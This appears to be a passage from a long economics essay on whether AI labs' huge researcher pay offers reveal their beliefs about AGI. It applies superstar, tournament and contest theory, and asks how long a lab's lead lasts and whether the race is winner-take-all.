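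In either case, nobody at the company could measure such a small improvement, before or after the hire. Both groups of managers could approve the offer in good conscience, and an outsider who sees only the offer can't tell which group approved it. The required improvements may be even smaller in practice, because pay spread over several years costs less in today's money.

Paying for a whole team is only slightly harder to justify than paying for one researcher. In an interview that Siegler quoted, Zuckerberg argued that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the 50 or 70 top researchers it needs. Seventy people at $100 million each would cost $7 billion. Managers who rule out AGI would need the team to raise the company's value by just under half a percent, and those betting on AGI would need it to improve their chance of winning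 by 0.875 percentage points. A team could plausibly achieve either, though someone could reasonably doubt it. If the team uses $300 billion of equipment, it would also pay for itself by making that equipment 2.3 percent more productive, whatever the equipment is for.

### Many beliefs fit one offer

Even an observer who knew that the whole $100 million was a bet on AGI could not work out the odds. In every row of this table, the researcher raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.0125 percentage points, and the bracketed terms come to exactly $100 million.

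| What the managers believe | Chance of AGI | Discount factor | Value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a long shot with a vast prize | 1% | 0.8 | $100 trillion |
| AGI is unlikely, with a very large prize | 10% | 0.8 | $10 trillion |
| AGI is likely, with a modest prize | 80% | 0.8 | $1.25 trillion |
| AGI is fairly likely, but about 17 years away | 40% | 0.2 | $10 trillion |

The row with the distant date is the least realistic, because someone hired in 2025 would probably have less influence on who wins in 2042. That would make c smaller, so the managers would need a larger prize or better odds to justify the same offer. The other rows are harder to dismiss. A manager who gives AGI a 1 percent chance and one who gives it an 80 percent chance can both offer $100 million, though most people would say the two disagree completely about AGI.

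The size of the prize is uncertain enough to produce differences like these on its own. Epoch AI suggests that automating huge amounts of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If the technology produced $20 trillion a year, a company that kept 5 percent of it as profit indefinitely would earn $1 trillion a year, which is worth $10 trillion at a discount rate of 10 percent. If it kept half, the prize would be worth $100 trillion. Two managers who agree on every technical question could still have estimates of V that differ tenfold, because they disagree about how much customers, workers and governments would let the winner keep. An observer who misjudges that share by some factor will misjudge p by the same factor.

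It is also hard to infer investors' expectations from a company's valuation. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue OpenAI would need to justify the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round. If investors want a 15 percent return and the company eventually turns 25 percent of its revenue into cash, it needs annual revenue of about $1.32 trillion after ten years. If they want 10 percent and the company turns 40 percent into cash, it needs $347 billion. The same valuation fits two revenue forecasts that differ almost fourfold. Peterson acknowledges that his method can't establish what investors actually expected, including whether they were counting on AI that improves itself. Meta's offers are even harder to interpret because outsiders don't have an announced price to start from.

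### Why the price is only a lower bound

The formula easily justifies $100 million, but it gives only the most a lab would pay. What the lab actually pays depends on competition. A lab willing to pay $500 million has no reason to offer that much to someone whose next-best offer is $5 million. OpenAI got one of the best researchers in the world for $1.9 million in 2016 partly for this reason, and partly because AI companies were worth less then.

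Auctions work in much the same way. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) studies auctions with rising bids, assuming that nobody bids more than they are willing to pay and nobody lets a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. Each bid is then the least the item could be worth to that bidder, and the winning bid is roughly the most it could be worth to the losers. Suppose the only other bidder for a researcher values them at $95 million. Meta can then win by offering about $100 million, whether it values the researcher at $101 million or $2 billion.

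The maximum for the losing bidders' valuations is less reliable in hiring than in the timber auctions Haile and Tamer examined. Unlike timber, researchers can turn down the highest bidder, and several of the people Meta wanted did. A lab that doesn't match an offer may expect to keep its researcher anyway, or it may not have the cash. So not matching doesn't show that the lab thinks the researcher is worth less than $100 million, let alone that it expects AGI later than Meta does.

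It is safer to infer that the winning lab thought the researcher was worth at least what it paid. At Meta, though, the pay shows what Zuckerberg was willing to have the company spend, not what the researcher was worth to the other shareholders.

In the formula, a $100 million offer means that W is at least $100 million. R alone could be that large, so the offer is consistent with a zero probability of AGI. W could also be many times larger than the offer, so the offer doesn't set a useful upper limit on the probability either. If pay rises from $5 million to $100 million, nobody's beliefs need to have changed, because the arrival of a second bidder with enough money could explain the whole increase.

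### What an observer would have to know

Rearranging the formula gives the lab's probability of AGI:

p = (W − R) ÷ (d × V × c)

An observer can use this formula only if they know everything on the right-hand side from a source other than the offer. Suppose a leaked memo shows that a lab would have paid up to $500 million for a researcher and expected $100 million of ordinary profit from them. It also shows that the lab valued the prize at $10 trillion, used a discount factor of 0.8, and estimated that the researcher would improve its chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points. The probability is then 10 percent. If the expected ordinary profit were $300 million, it would be 5 percent. If the profit were still $100 million but the improvement were 0.02 percentage points, it would be 25 percent. Probably no one could estimate one person's effect on the race precisely enough to choose between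 0.02 and 0.05.

Some of these quantities would be easier to estimate than others. A record of the price at which a lab gave up on a candidate would be good evidence of W. Pay for equally rare specialists at companies with no interest in AGI would give some idea of R. An observer would probably need the lab's internal plans to estimate V and c.

Filling the gaps with executives' public statements makes the argument circular. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat technology companies' spending on AI as an implicit forecast. They give it some weight because the companies are risking real money. However, they warn that the companies that invest the most often also make the boldest claims about timing, so the spending does not independently confirm the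 claims. Similarly, if someone takes the size of the payoff from Zuckerberg's speeches and then calculates from his pay offers that he expects AGI soon, that conclusion rests mostly on the speeches.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest that the largest companies may spend so much on AI partly because few of their other investment options look as attractive. Such a company will accept a lower return, which raises d and makes a large offer easier to justify at any given probability of AGI.

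Changes in pay could be better evidence of a lab's beliefs than the level of pay. Aguirregabiria shows that an economist can infer something about a firm's beliefs from an event that alters a rival's costs but not the firm's own costs or revenue. If the firm then changes its prices, it must have changed its mind about what the rival will do. The equivalent for AI labs would be news that made AGI seem closer without affecting ordinary profits. Such news is rare, because most results that make AGI look closer also make the next product more valuable. The failure of Llama 4 isn't an example, since it damaged Meta's commercial prospects as well as its position in any race to AGI.

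Manski recommended asking people directly what they expect. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents for the percent chance that they will lose their job or become a victim of crime. Manski argued for combining answers like these with data on what people choose. For the labs, this would mean asking the people who approve the offers how likely they think AGI is, when they expect it, and what the researcher would be worth without it. The survey would have to be confidential, because an executive who expects investors to read the answers has the same reasons to exaggerate as one giving an interview.

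## Can ordinary superstar economics explain the pay?

Managers who rule out AGI can still justify a $100 million offer if they expect the researcher to add that much to ordinary profit. It is less obvious why they would pay one researcher so much more than a colleague who is nearly as good. Economists worked out an answer decades ago for similar pay gaps among singers, athletes and chief executives.

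### Why small differences in talent can produce large ones in pay

Epoch AI's 2026 essay on researcher pay centers on an argument from the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper, "The Economics of Superstars." The superstar effect Rosen described requires two conditions. The first is that a person's work can reach a large market. An actor can make one film for a hundred million viewers, while a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with a ratio of 1.4 for truck drivers.

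The other condition is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality. A Taylor Swift fan who misses her concert can't make up for it by seeing Ed Sheeran twice. Without this condition, employers would hire several cheaper people instead of a star. *Superstars & Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, applies the same idea to jobs. A company can't combine several workers into one "super-worker", so it has to give the job to one of them, and wages need not be proportional to skill.

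When both conditions hold, pay is convex in talent, meaning each step up in ability adds more to pay than the step before. A better performer attracts more customers and can charge each of them more. Suppose three singers differ by equal steps in ability. The first sells 100,000 tickets at $10, the second 200,000 at $20 and the third 300,000 at $30. They take in $1 million, $4 million and $9 million, so the first step is worth $3 million and the second $5 million.

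Economists disagree about how good the stars are. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argued that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. If he is right, a researcher who earns thirty times as much as a colleague may be far better at the job. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, doubted that stars in the arts are more talented than others. Fame could be worth paying for in AI too, because it helps a lab recruit. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for an investment firm, compared a famous hire to a star quarterback who draws other players to a team, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

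### The evidence from chief executives

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), turned Rosen's idea into an equation that they could check against data. In their model, a talented chief executive raises a company's value by some percentage. One percent of a large company is worth more than one percent of a small one, so the largest company outbids the rest for the best executive, the second largest gets the second best, and so on. At each rank, the extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value that person would add there. Adding up those steps from the bottom of the ranking gives the pay at any point in it:

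Pay = D × S₀^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

- *S* is the size of the executive's own company, measured by the market value of its shares plus its debt.
- *S₀* is the size of a reference company, here the 250th largest in the country. It represents the demand from all the other companies that could bid.
- *D* is higher when talent has a larger effect on a company's value, and when ability falls off more quickly below the top.
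- *γ* (gamma) describes how an executive's effect grows with the company. If it is 1, a given executive adds the same percentage to a large company as to a small one.
- *α* (alpha) describes how unequal companies are in size, and *β* (beta) describes how talent varies among the best candidates.

Gabaix and Landier estimated α and γ at about 1 and β at about two thirds, so the exponent is two thirds for S₀ and one third for S. If one company becomes eight times as large while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay doubles. If every company becomes eight times as large, pay also becomes eight times as high, because they all bid more for the same executives.

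The 500 largest American companies became about six times as valuable between 1980 and 2003, after inflation, and chief executives' pay also rose about sixfold. The two continued to move together during the financial crisis. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17 percent from 2007 to 2009 and pay fell by 28 percent. Over the next two years, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent.

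The model also estimates how much better the best executives are. The 250th largest company was worth about $25 billion in 2003. If it could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. Yet in the model the best executive earns 530 percent more than the 250th. The $25 billion company can't afford that difference, but at a company worth $2.5 trillion, the same 0.016 percent would be about $400 million.

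However, Gabaix and Landier calculated how large differences in talent must be if companies bid against each other as the model assumes, without measuring anyone's ability. They point out that boards judge candidates on imperfect evidence, so the true differences are surely larger. They also describe their theory as one of average pay, not outliers, which seriously limits its use in explaining Meta's highest offers.

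The theory also fails for an earlier period. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, found that the pay of top executives at large American firms barely changed from the late 1940s to the 1970s, although the firms grew. Gabaix and Landier suggest this may be because companies at the time trained their own chief executives and didn't poach them from other firms, so larger companies had no need to pay more. AI labs hire from one another, so the later period is probably the better guide to their pay.

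### What happens when the bidders grow

If every company bidding for AI researchers became five times as large, the equation would predict a fivefold rise in pay at the top. Someone who earned $4 million would earn $20 million, even if their talent and everyone's expectations of AGI stayed the same. If only one company grew that much, its top pay would rise by about 70 percent.

Growth of this kind could explain much of the increase over the past decade. Epoch AI's estimate of a star's pay in 2026 is about sixteen times what OpenAI paid one in 2016. OpenAI's entire 2016 budget was tiny compared with what Meta planned to spend in 2025, so the amount at stake in hiring the right researcher could plausibly have grown sixteenfold. The model would also explain why stars already earned over ten times as much as their colleagues in 2016. When all the bidders grow together, pay near the top rises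 by the same factor for everyone, so the relative gaps stay the same.

"Size" is harder to define for an AI lab. Market value was the best measure for chief executives, but most of Meta's value comes from advertising, which a researcher who trains language models may hardly affect. The lab's computing budget is probably a better measure.

### Compute makes good researchers more valuable

Computing power, or compute, and research talent are what economists call complements, which means that having more of one makes the other more valuable. If a researcher gets 1 percent more from a $10 billion compute budget, the lab gets results that would otherwise have cost an extra $100 million. With a $1 billion budget, the researcher would need a 10 percent improvement to be worth as much. With $70 billion, roughly Meta's planned capital spending for 2025, about 0.14 percent would be enough.

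Zuckerberg told The Information that researchers' pay is small next to the cost of the data centres. That alone doesn't justify the pay, because a small expense can still be a waste of money. The researcher also has to improve what the equipment produces by more than a cheaper researcher would.

Meta's total capital spending is also too large a figure to use here, because many of the company's chips serve existing products that a new training method may not help. If a researcher's work affected only a tenth of a $70 billion budget, it would have to make that tenth 1.4 percent more productive to justify $100 million in pay. That still seems possible for someone who improves how the lab trains its main model.

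Epoch AI attributes labs' inability to replace a star with several good researchers to limited compute. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them, and a researcher who is "merely very good" gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $100 million, the lab could reasonably pay up to $100 million more for the star, even though the star gets an insight from only one more experiment in ten.

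This example assumes that the other researchers all learn the same things. If they had different strengths, a second one might well find the third insight. The essay discusses a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers look for ideas independently, and each additional researcher of the same quality is worth much less than the one before. It notes that researchers might instead coordinate or have different ideas. If the value of extra stars falls that quickly, superstar economics can justify a lab's first few expensive hires much more easily than the 50 or 70 that Zuckerberg mentioned.

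The compute argument also helps explain why technology companies, as Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* points out, long admired the "10x engineer" but didn't pay anyone ten times as much. Google and Facebook already had billions of users, so they met Rosen's first condition. The second may have been weaker, because a company can usually divide the work on ordinary software among many engineers. A lab with limited compute has to choose which experiments to run, and it can't choose better just by adding staff. Freethink attributes the change in pay to the race to AGI, but it also notes that labs now sell much the same products and compete mainly on how well their models work, which companies would do even if they expected only better chatbots.

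Epoch AI attributes the pay partly to the superstar effect and partly to the race between labs, which makes even a small lead valuable. It compares the labs to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Many top researchers also manage teams, so their pay covers more than their own research.

The essay also acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality. RE-Bench, a test from the research organisation METR, contains small, separate tasks, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. Labs may also be wrong about how much quality matters. The same pattern of pay could also arise if researchers need several skills and each multiplies the value of the others, because a few people would then be far more productive than everyone else. We therefore can't tell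 from a hundredfold difference in pay whether the higher-paid researcher is 5 percent better or a hundred times better.

Epoch AI applies this to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If stars are only slightly better than their colleagues, an AI that matched a star would speed up research only slightly more than one that matched an ordinary researcher. Epoch AI also expects the superstar effect to strengthen as more people use AI and researchers come to direct large numbers of AI assistants. If so, $100 million a year might one day be too little, even if nobody's AGI timeline changes.

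Avi Goldfarb, the business professor who thought $100 million could be reasonable for a star at Meta, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that someone who raised figures like Meta's profit by 10 percent would be underpaid at that amount. Ten percent of Meta's 2024 profit is $6.2 billion, so a researcher could add far less and still be worth $100 million. But since nobody knows how much AI will change, Goldfarb said, "it's not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid."

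### Athletes, traders and Chinese labs

Athletes' pay shows how much employers will spend on talent when AGI isn't a factor. According to Freethink, Lionel Messi's 2017 contract with the football club Barcelona was worth $600 million, and the baseball player Shohei Ohtani signed for $700 million over ten years. tutor2u's *The Economics of Superstars*, citing Forbes, puts the combined earnings of the 100 best-paid athletes at $3.8 billion in the year to June 2018. The average, $38 million, is close to Epoch AI's estimate for a star researcher.

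The comparison is weaker when it comes to how employers set pay. A club can estimate what a player will add in ticket sales, sponsorship and merchandise. Film studios make similar estimates, though they can be badly wrong. Johnny Depp earned $20 million for "The Lone Ranger", which lost Disney $160 million. A lab has much less evidence for estimating what a researcher will add.

Traders at financial firms are a closer match in one respect, because they also use an expensive resource that their employer owns. A trader who earns an extra 1 percent on $10 billion of a firm's capital brings in $100 million, the same as the researcher with the $10 billion compute budget. But the firm can see the trader's profit at the end of the year, while nobody can directly observe the researcher's 1 percent. Freethink claims that top traders earn about as much as top athletes but gives no figures, and traders'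 contracts are typically confidential, so traders are better evidence for the reasoning than for the size of the pay.

Chinese labs pay much less than American ones for the same work. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, reports packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year for elite specialists. Recruiters said a senior DeepSeek researcher would no longer consider a lower offer competitive.

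A few people earn far more. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relays a report that Guo Daya could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That figure came from unnamed sources and depended on the value of his stock options. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that only a few people on each company's model team earn over 100 million yuan, while 10 to 20 people at each large company earn over 10 million.

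| Person or group | Reported pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shohei Ohtani, baseball player | $70 million, averaged over ten years | Freethink |
| The 100 best-paid athletes, 2018 | $38 million on average | tutor2u |
| Star at an American frontier lab | over $30 million | Epoch AI |
| Guo Daya, ByteDance | up to $14.7 million on average | Wang |
| Elite specialist at a Chinese lab | up to $2.78 million | ChinaTechNews |

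The superstar model predicts China's lower pay if Chinese companies have less at stake and mostly hire from one another. Gabaix and Landier found that the size of a country's large companies explained about half of the variation in chief executives' pay across 17 countries. The American and Chinese markets for AI researchers aren't completely separate, since Tencent has hired stars from Silicon Valley. But Semafor reported that Beijing was restricting overseas travel for AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which would make it harder for American labs to bid for them.

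Chinese companies could be paying less because they think AGI is further away. Tencent has an AGI Research Center, but the companies' plans don't settle the question. The recent trend in China is harder to explain this way. ChinaTechNews reports that fewer teams there are training their own general-purpose models, yet pay for the best people has stayed high. Carmakers and drug companies have joined the bidding because they want people who can use AI to cut costs, which doesn't depend on AGI.

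### The jump in 2025

Superstar economics is weakest at explaining the summer of 2025, when Meta was promising a handful of people around ten times what senior research scientists ordinarily earned. In the Gabaix and Landier equation, a company would have to be a thousand times as large as its rivals for size alone to explain paying ten times as much. But Google and Microsoft were both worth more than Meta. The number of people using AI didn't grow tenfold in a few weeks either.

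Meta's plans for compute could have changed faster than its spending. PYMNTS's *Meta Investing 'Hundreds of Billions of Dollars' in AI Infrastructure* reported Zuckerberg's pledge of July 14, 2025, and later that month Fortune (2025) reported that Meta expected similarly large growth in capital spending in 2026. Someone who joined that summer would do much of their work on computers Meta had yet to build, so it made sense to base the offer on future budgets. This may account for part of the jump in pay, but Google and Microsoft were also building large data centres, and neither started the bidding.

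Pay can also jump when employers start to compete harder, even if the work is worth no more. Baseball players' salaries soared in the mid-1970s, after players won the right to sell their services to other teams. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if 10 percent of companies decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as other companies of the same size do, the pay of all chief executives roughly doubles, because the other companies have to raise pay to compete for the same people. If the 10 percent pay three times as much, the same formula gives a rise of more than sixfold.

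Labs in both the US and China have raised pay after competitors made large offers. OpenAI began to improve its pay after Meta's offers, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. In China, a large company tried to poach engineers from leading startups in late 2025 by offering triple their salaries. The startups then had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep their staff. The startups' new pay reveals little about their expectations of AGI, because they were responding to a competitor.

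Meta's willingness to go first still needs explaining. In the model, companies can differ in how much they think talent matters, and Gabaix and Landier note that a board's view on this may be irrational. Either the failure of Llama 4 or a new belief that AGI was close could have convinced Zuckerberg that better researchers would make a much larger difference than he had thought.

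## Is the contest between labs winner-take-all, and does the pay show that they think so?

Competition between labs could explain why Zuckerberg suddenly put a higher value on better researchers, if he thought the first lab to reach AGI would take most of the gain. People in this debate often confuse two economic theories about prizes. Contest theory deals with rivals, such as companies, that spend money to win something, and it is the only one of the two that bears on whether labs expect a winner-take-all race. Tournament theory deals with employees competing for promotion inside one company, and it gives a reason to pay a star more than the star's own work is worth.

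### Prizes inside a company

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979; journal version 1981), Lazear and Rosen used tournament theory to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills have not tripled overnight. They argued that the president's salary is partly a prize, which makes everyone who hopes to win it work harder for years beforehand.

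Suppose two equally able vice-presidents each produce work worth $1 million. The company pays $1.5 million to the one it promotes and $500,000 to the other. It pays out $2 million for $2 million of work, so it loses nothing, but the winner earns more than their work is worth and the loser earns less. The gap between the two salaries should be just large enough to make extra effort worthwhile:

Gap in pay = value of a little extra output ÷ how much that output raises the chance of winning

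If the extra output is worth $1,000 to the company and raises a worker's chance of promotion by a tenth of a percentage point, the right pay gap is $1 million. If luck matters more, and the same output raises the chance by only half as much, the gap has to be $2 million. Lazear and Rosen expected companies to use such prizes where ranking people is easier than measuring what each one produces.

Some of this fits AI labs well. Nobody has a good measure of a researcher's output, and luck matters a lot when large experiments can fail. A lab might therefore pay its chief scientist far more than that person contributes, to motivate several hundred people who want the job.

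But Meta's most extreme offers went to people at other companies, and a prize for outsiders does little to motivate insiders. *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion* (Chan, 1996) showed that opening a position to outsiders lowers the existing staff's chances of promotion and so their incentive to work. A company can offset this by favouring its own people, so that an outsider has to be clearly better to get the job. *External Recruitment and Intrafirm Mobility* (Chan, 2006) found support for this in the personnel records of an American financial company, where outside hires were more likely to win later promotions. Outsiders also bring new ideas, as IZA World of Labor points out, and Meta plainly wanted those after Llama 4.

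Tournament theory probably explains pay within labs better than it explains the offers of 2025. If the whole industry were one tournament, a young researcher at OpenAI might work hard in the hope of an offer from Meta, but OpenAI would benefit from that work while Meta paid for the prize. No single company has a reason to fund a prize on those terms. The theory also doesn't depend on what labs believe about AGI.

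### Contests between companies

A patent race is the clearest case of a winner-take-all contest between companies. The first to make an invention gets the exclusive right to sell it, and a company that finishes a week later gets nothing. AI labs have no such right to stop others from building a capable model, so if their race is winner-take-all, it must be for some reason other than patent law.

Economists often analyse spending on a prize with a model named after Gordon Tullock. Hausken (2016) lists research budgets, monopolies and promotions among the prizes to which they have applied this kind of analysis. In the version that *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* sets out, each rival chooses how much to spend without knowing what the others will choose, and nobody gets their money back. Applied to labs, the chance that lab *i* wins is:

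pᵢ = xᵢᴿ ÷ (x₁ᴿ + x₂ᴿ + … + xₙᴿ)

- *xᵢ* is what lab *i* spends, and *n* is the number of labs.
- *R* describes how decisive spending is. When R is 1, a lab that accounts for 30 percent of the spending has a 30 percent chance of winning. As R grows, the biggest spender becomes more and more certain to win.

The lab's expected gain is pᵢ × V − xᵢ, where V is the value of the prize. Each lab keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize. If n labs are equal and R is 1, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, which for five labs is 4/25, or 16 percent. For a $1 trillion prize, each of the five would spend $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so its expected gain after spending is only $40 billion.

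Rivals can spend even more of the prize than this. The legal scholar Richard Posner assumed that their total spending would equal its full value. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game* (1993) that rational rivals together never spend more than the prize on average, however strongly spending determines who wins. So if labs together spent more than they could reasonably hope to win, they would either be making a mistake or valuing something besides money.

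In the model, heavy spending alone doesn't show whether a lab expects the contest to be winner-take-all. The formula for pᵢ can also describe a lab's share of a market, as *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, notes in an example where partners divide what they produce together. A lab that expects a 20 percent chance of $1 trillion and a lab that expects 20 percent of a $1 trillion market face the same calculation, and both will spend $160 billion unless they dislike risk. Dickson observes that the literature has mostly assumed that one rival gets everything, and that this is often a poor description of real contests.

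Several quite different races would draw the same spending from five equal labs:

| What the labs are competing for | R | Spending by each lab |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, all of it to the winner | 1 | $160 billion |
| A $1 trillion market, shared in proportion to spending | 1 | $160 billion |
| A 10 percent chance of AGI worth $10 trillion to the winner | 1 | $160 billion |
| A $2 trillion market in which spending matters less | 0.5 | $160 billion |

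An observer can conclude from the $160 billion that the labs think they are competing for something large. The observer can't tell from it whether the labs think that is AGI or office software, or whether they expect one winner or several.

Researcher pay is one part of what a lab spends to compete. In the $1 trillion example, another $100 million raises a lab's chance of winning by about 0.01 percentage points, whether the lab spends it on chips or on a person. A lab that shifts money from chips to researchers has probably concluded that researchers now improve its chances more per dollar. The shift is evidence of how the lab thinks it can win, but not of how the winnings will be divided.

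Changes in spending are somewhat more informative. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, September 2025) described a market that had gone in about a year from a fight between Google and OpenAI to an open competition among five companies. In the Tullock model, moving from two equal rivals to five reduces each one's spending from 25 percent of the prize to 16 percent. The labs' spending rose instead, which suggests that they came to think the prize was larger or that money had become more decisive. But they also had more money to spend, which the model leaves out because it assumes every rival can spend as much as it likes.

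### How long does a lead last?

So far, no lab has stayed ahead for long. By one count, the leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June but warned that the lead could be brief. By the third quarter Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus.

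Models that companies give away are only about four months behind the best models that customers pay for, on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Competition has also driven companies to cut prices sharply, which a company that had taken the whole market would not need to do. The price of having AI process a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026.

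The index somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because it can record a new leader when one model beats another by a trivial margin. It also covers only released models, and a lab could have a much better one in-house.

Leading the market still pays well. On Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic nevertheless received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Customers with difficult work will evidently pay a lot more for a better model. They also want the newest one, since over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The market looks like a series of short races in which the leader earns much more than the others but has to win again a few months later.

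Even a short lead could justify a star's pay. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint, or about $630 million a week. If seven weeks in the lead raised its sales by 10 percent, that would add $440 million. If a quarter of that were left after the cost of serving customers, the gain would be about $110 million. A researcher who put a lab in first place instead of second once in a year could therefore be worth $100 million to it, even if it expected to lose the lead within weeks. The 10 percent and the quarter are guesses, but the result doesn't depend on them much, because the larger labs' revenue is growing so quickly.

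Talent may be a temporary advantage. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult*, a set of slides from New York University's business school, reports that Alphabet lost 5.4 percent of its market value in 2026 when Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left to found a startup. It treats such reactions as a sign of a young industry and predicts that star researchers will matter less as the industry matures. If labs agreed, they would have a reason to pay heavily now even if they didn't expect a single winner.

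### Could the next lead be different?

Past turnover would be a poor guide if AI began to do most AI research. A lab with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one faster, so its lead would grow instead of shrinking. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing over 80 percent of the code added to the company's software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this was leading to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors.

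This argument needs one more step to show that the contest is winner-take-all. Suppose two labs follow the same path, with the second always two months behind. When the first builds an AI that doubles the speed of its research, it does work in the next two months that would have taken four at the old speed. The second lab then builds the same AI and doubles its own speed. The gap between their models has grown from two months of old-speed work to four, but the second lab can now do that work in two months, so it is still two months behind.

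A lab's lead becomes permanent only if the lab can use its better model to hold rivals back or pull further ahead. For example, it might stop publishing research that rivals could learn from, or win so many customers that rivals can no longer afford chips. If progress were extremely fast, a two-month lead might be enough to do something nobody could reverse. But the second lab can hire the leader's staff, study its products and avoid its failed experiments, which would help it catch up. Whether people expect a lead to compound depends mostly on which of these effects they think would be stronger.

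The evidence so far weakly favours the second group. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, yet Anthropic lost ground within months. But writing code is only part of research, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet fully improve itself. Nobody has observed what happens to a lead once it can.

In the summer of 2025, Meta was well behind and spent billions to catch up. That is hard to reconcile with a strong belief that small leads grow into permanent ones, since a company so far behind would then have little hope. The spending makes more sense if Zuckerberg thought that leads were temporary, or at least that they hadn't started compounding yet.

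### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave a fuller account of the stakes in its October 2026 prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so executives have more reason to be careful there than on a podcast.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is the closest any lab has come to telling investors that the race depends on automating research. But a company can need a technology to keep up with its rivals without expecting it to produce a single winner. Airlines had to buy jets once their competitors did, and several airlines survived. If every leading lab closes the loop, they may keep sharing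 the market.

Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", which is the opposite of what happens in a winner-take-all race. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so neither warning is a prediction. Together, they suggest that Anthropic is unsure whether its market will have one winner or many. An earlier draft leaned towards repeated short races. In that draft, Anthropic wrote that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

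Anthropic gave no explicit figure for the size of its market but, according to Mint, effectively suggested $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the work knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. Fortune (2026) explained in August that companies often use such totals to justify valuations far above what their revenue would support. The New York University slides call the measure a "gaming tool" and describe a $22 trillion estimate for xAI as "more hallucination than estimate".

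A large market also differs from a large prize for one company. According to the slides, a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic would require about $1.2 trillion in annual revenue after ten years, if the company kept 30 percent of it as profit after tax and investors wanted a 10 percent return. That revenue is 3 percent of a $40 trillion market, so an investor who paid that price could expect Anthropic to be one of several successful labs. The price would also suit an investor who gave Anthropic a 15 percent chance of taking a fifth of the market, or $8 trillion a year, and an 85 percent chance of earning nothing. Like OpenAI's valuation, it doesn't show which of these views investors hold.

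Epoch AI's essay on researcher pay describes the labs as taking an "all in or nothing" approach, but its author is unsure what exactly they are racing toward. Anthropic's prospectus calls its goal "Powerful AI," which, as quoted in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains." That comes close to the usual definition of AGI. So Anthropic, at least, does appear to be aiming at AGI, and the prospectus shows this more directly than salaries do.

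### Pauses and calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. OpenAI held back a new model that month after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). These seem like strange choices for companies that believe the first to reach AGI takes everything.

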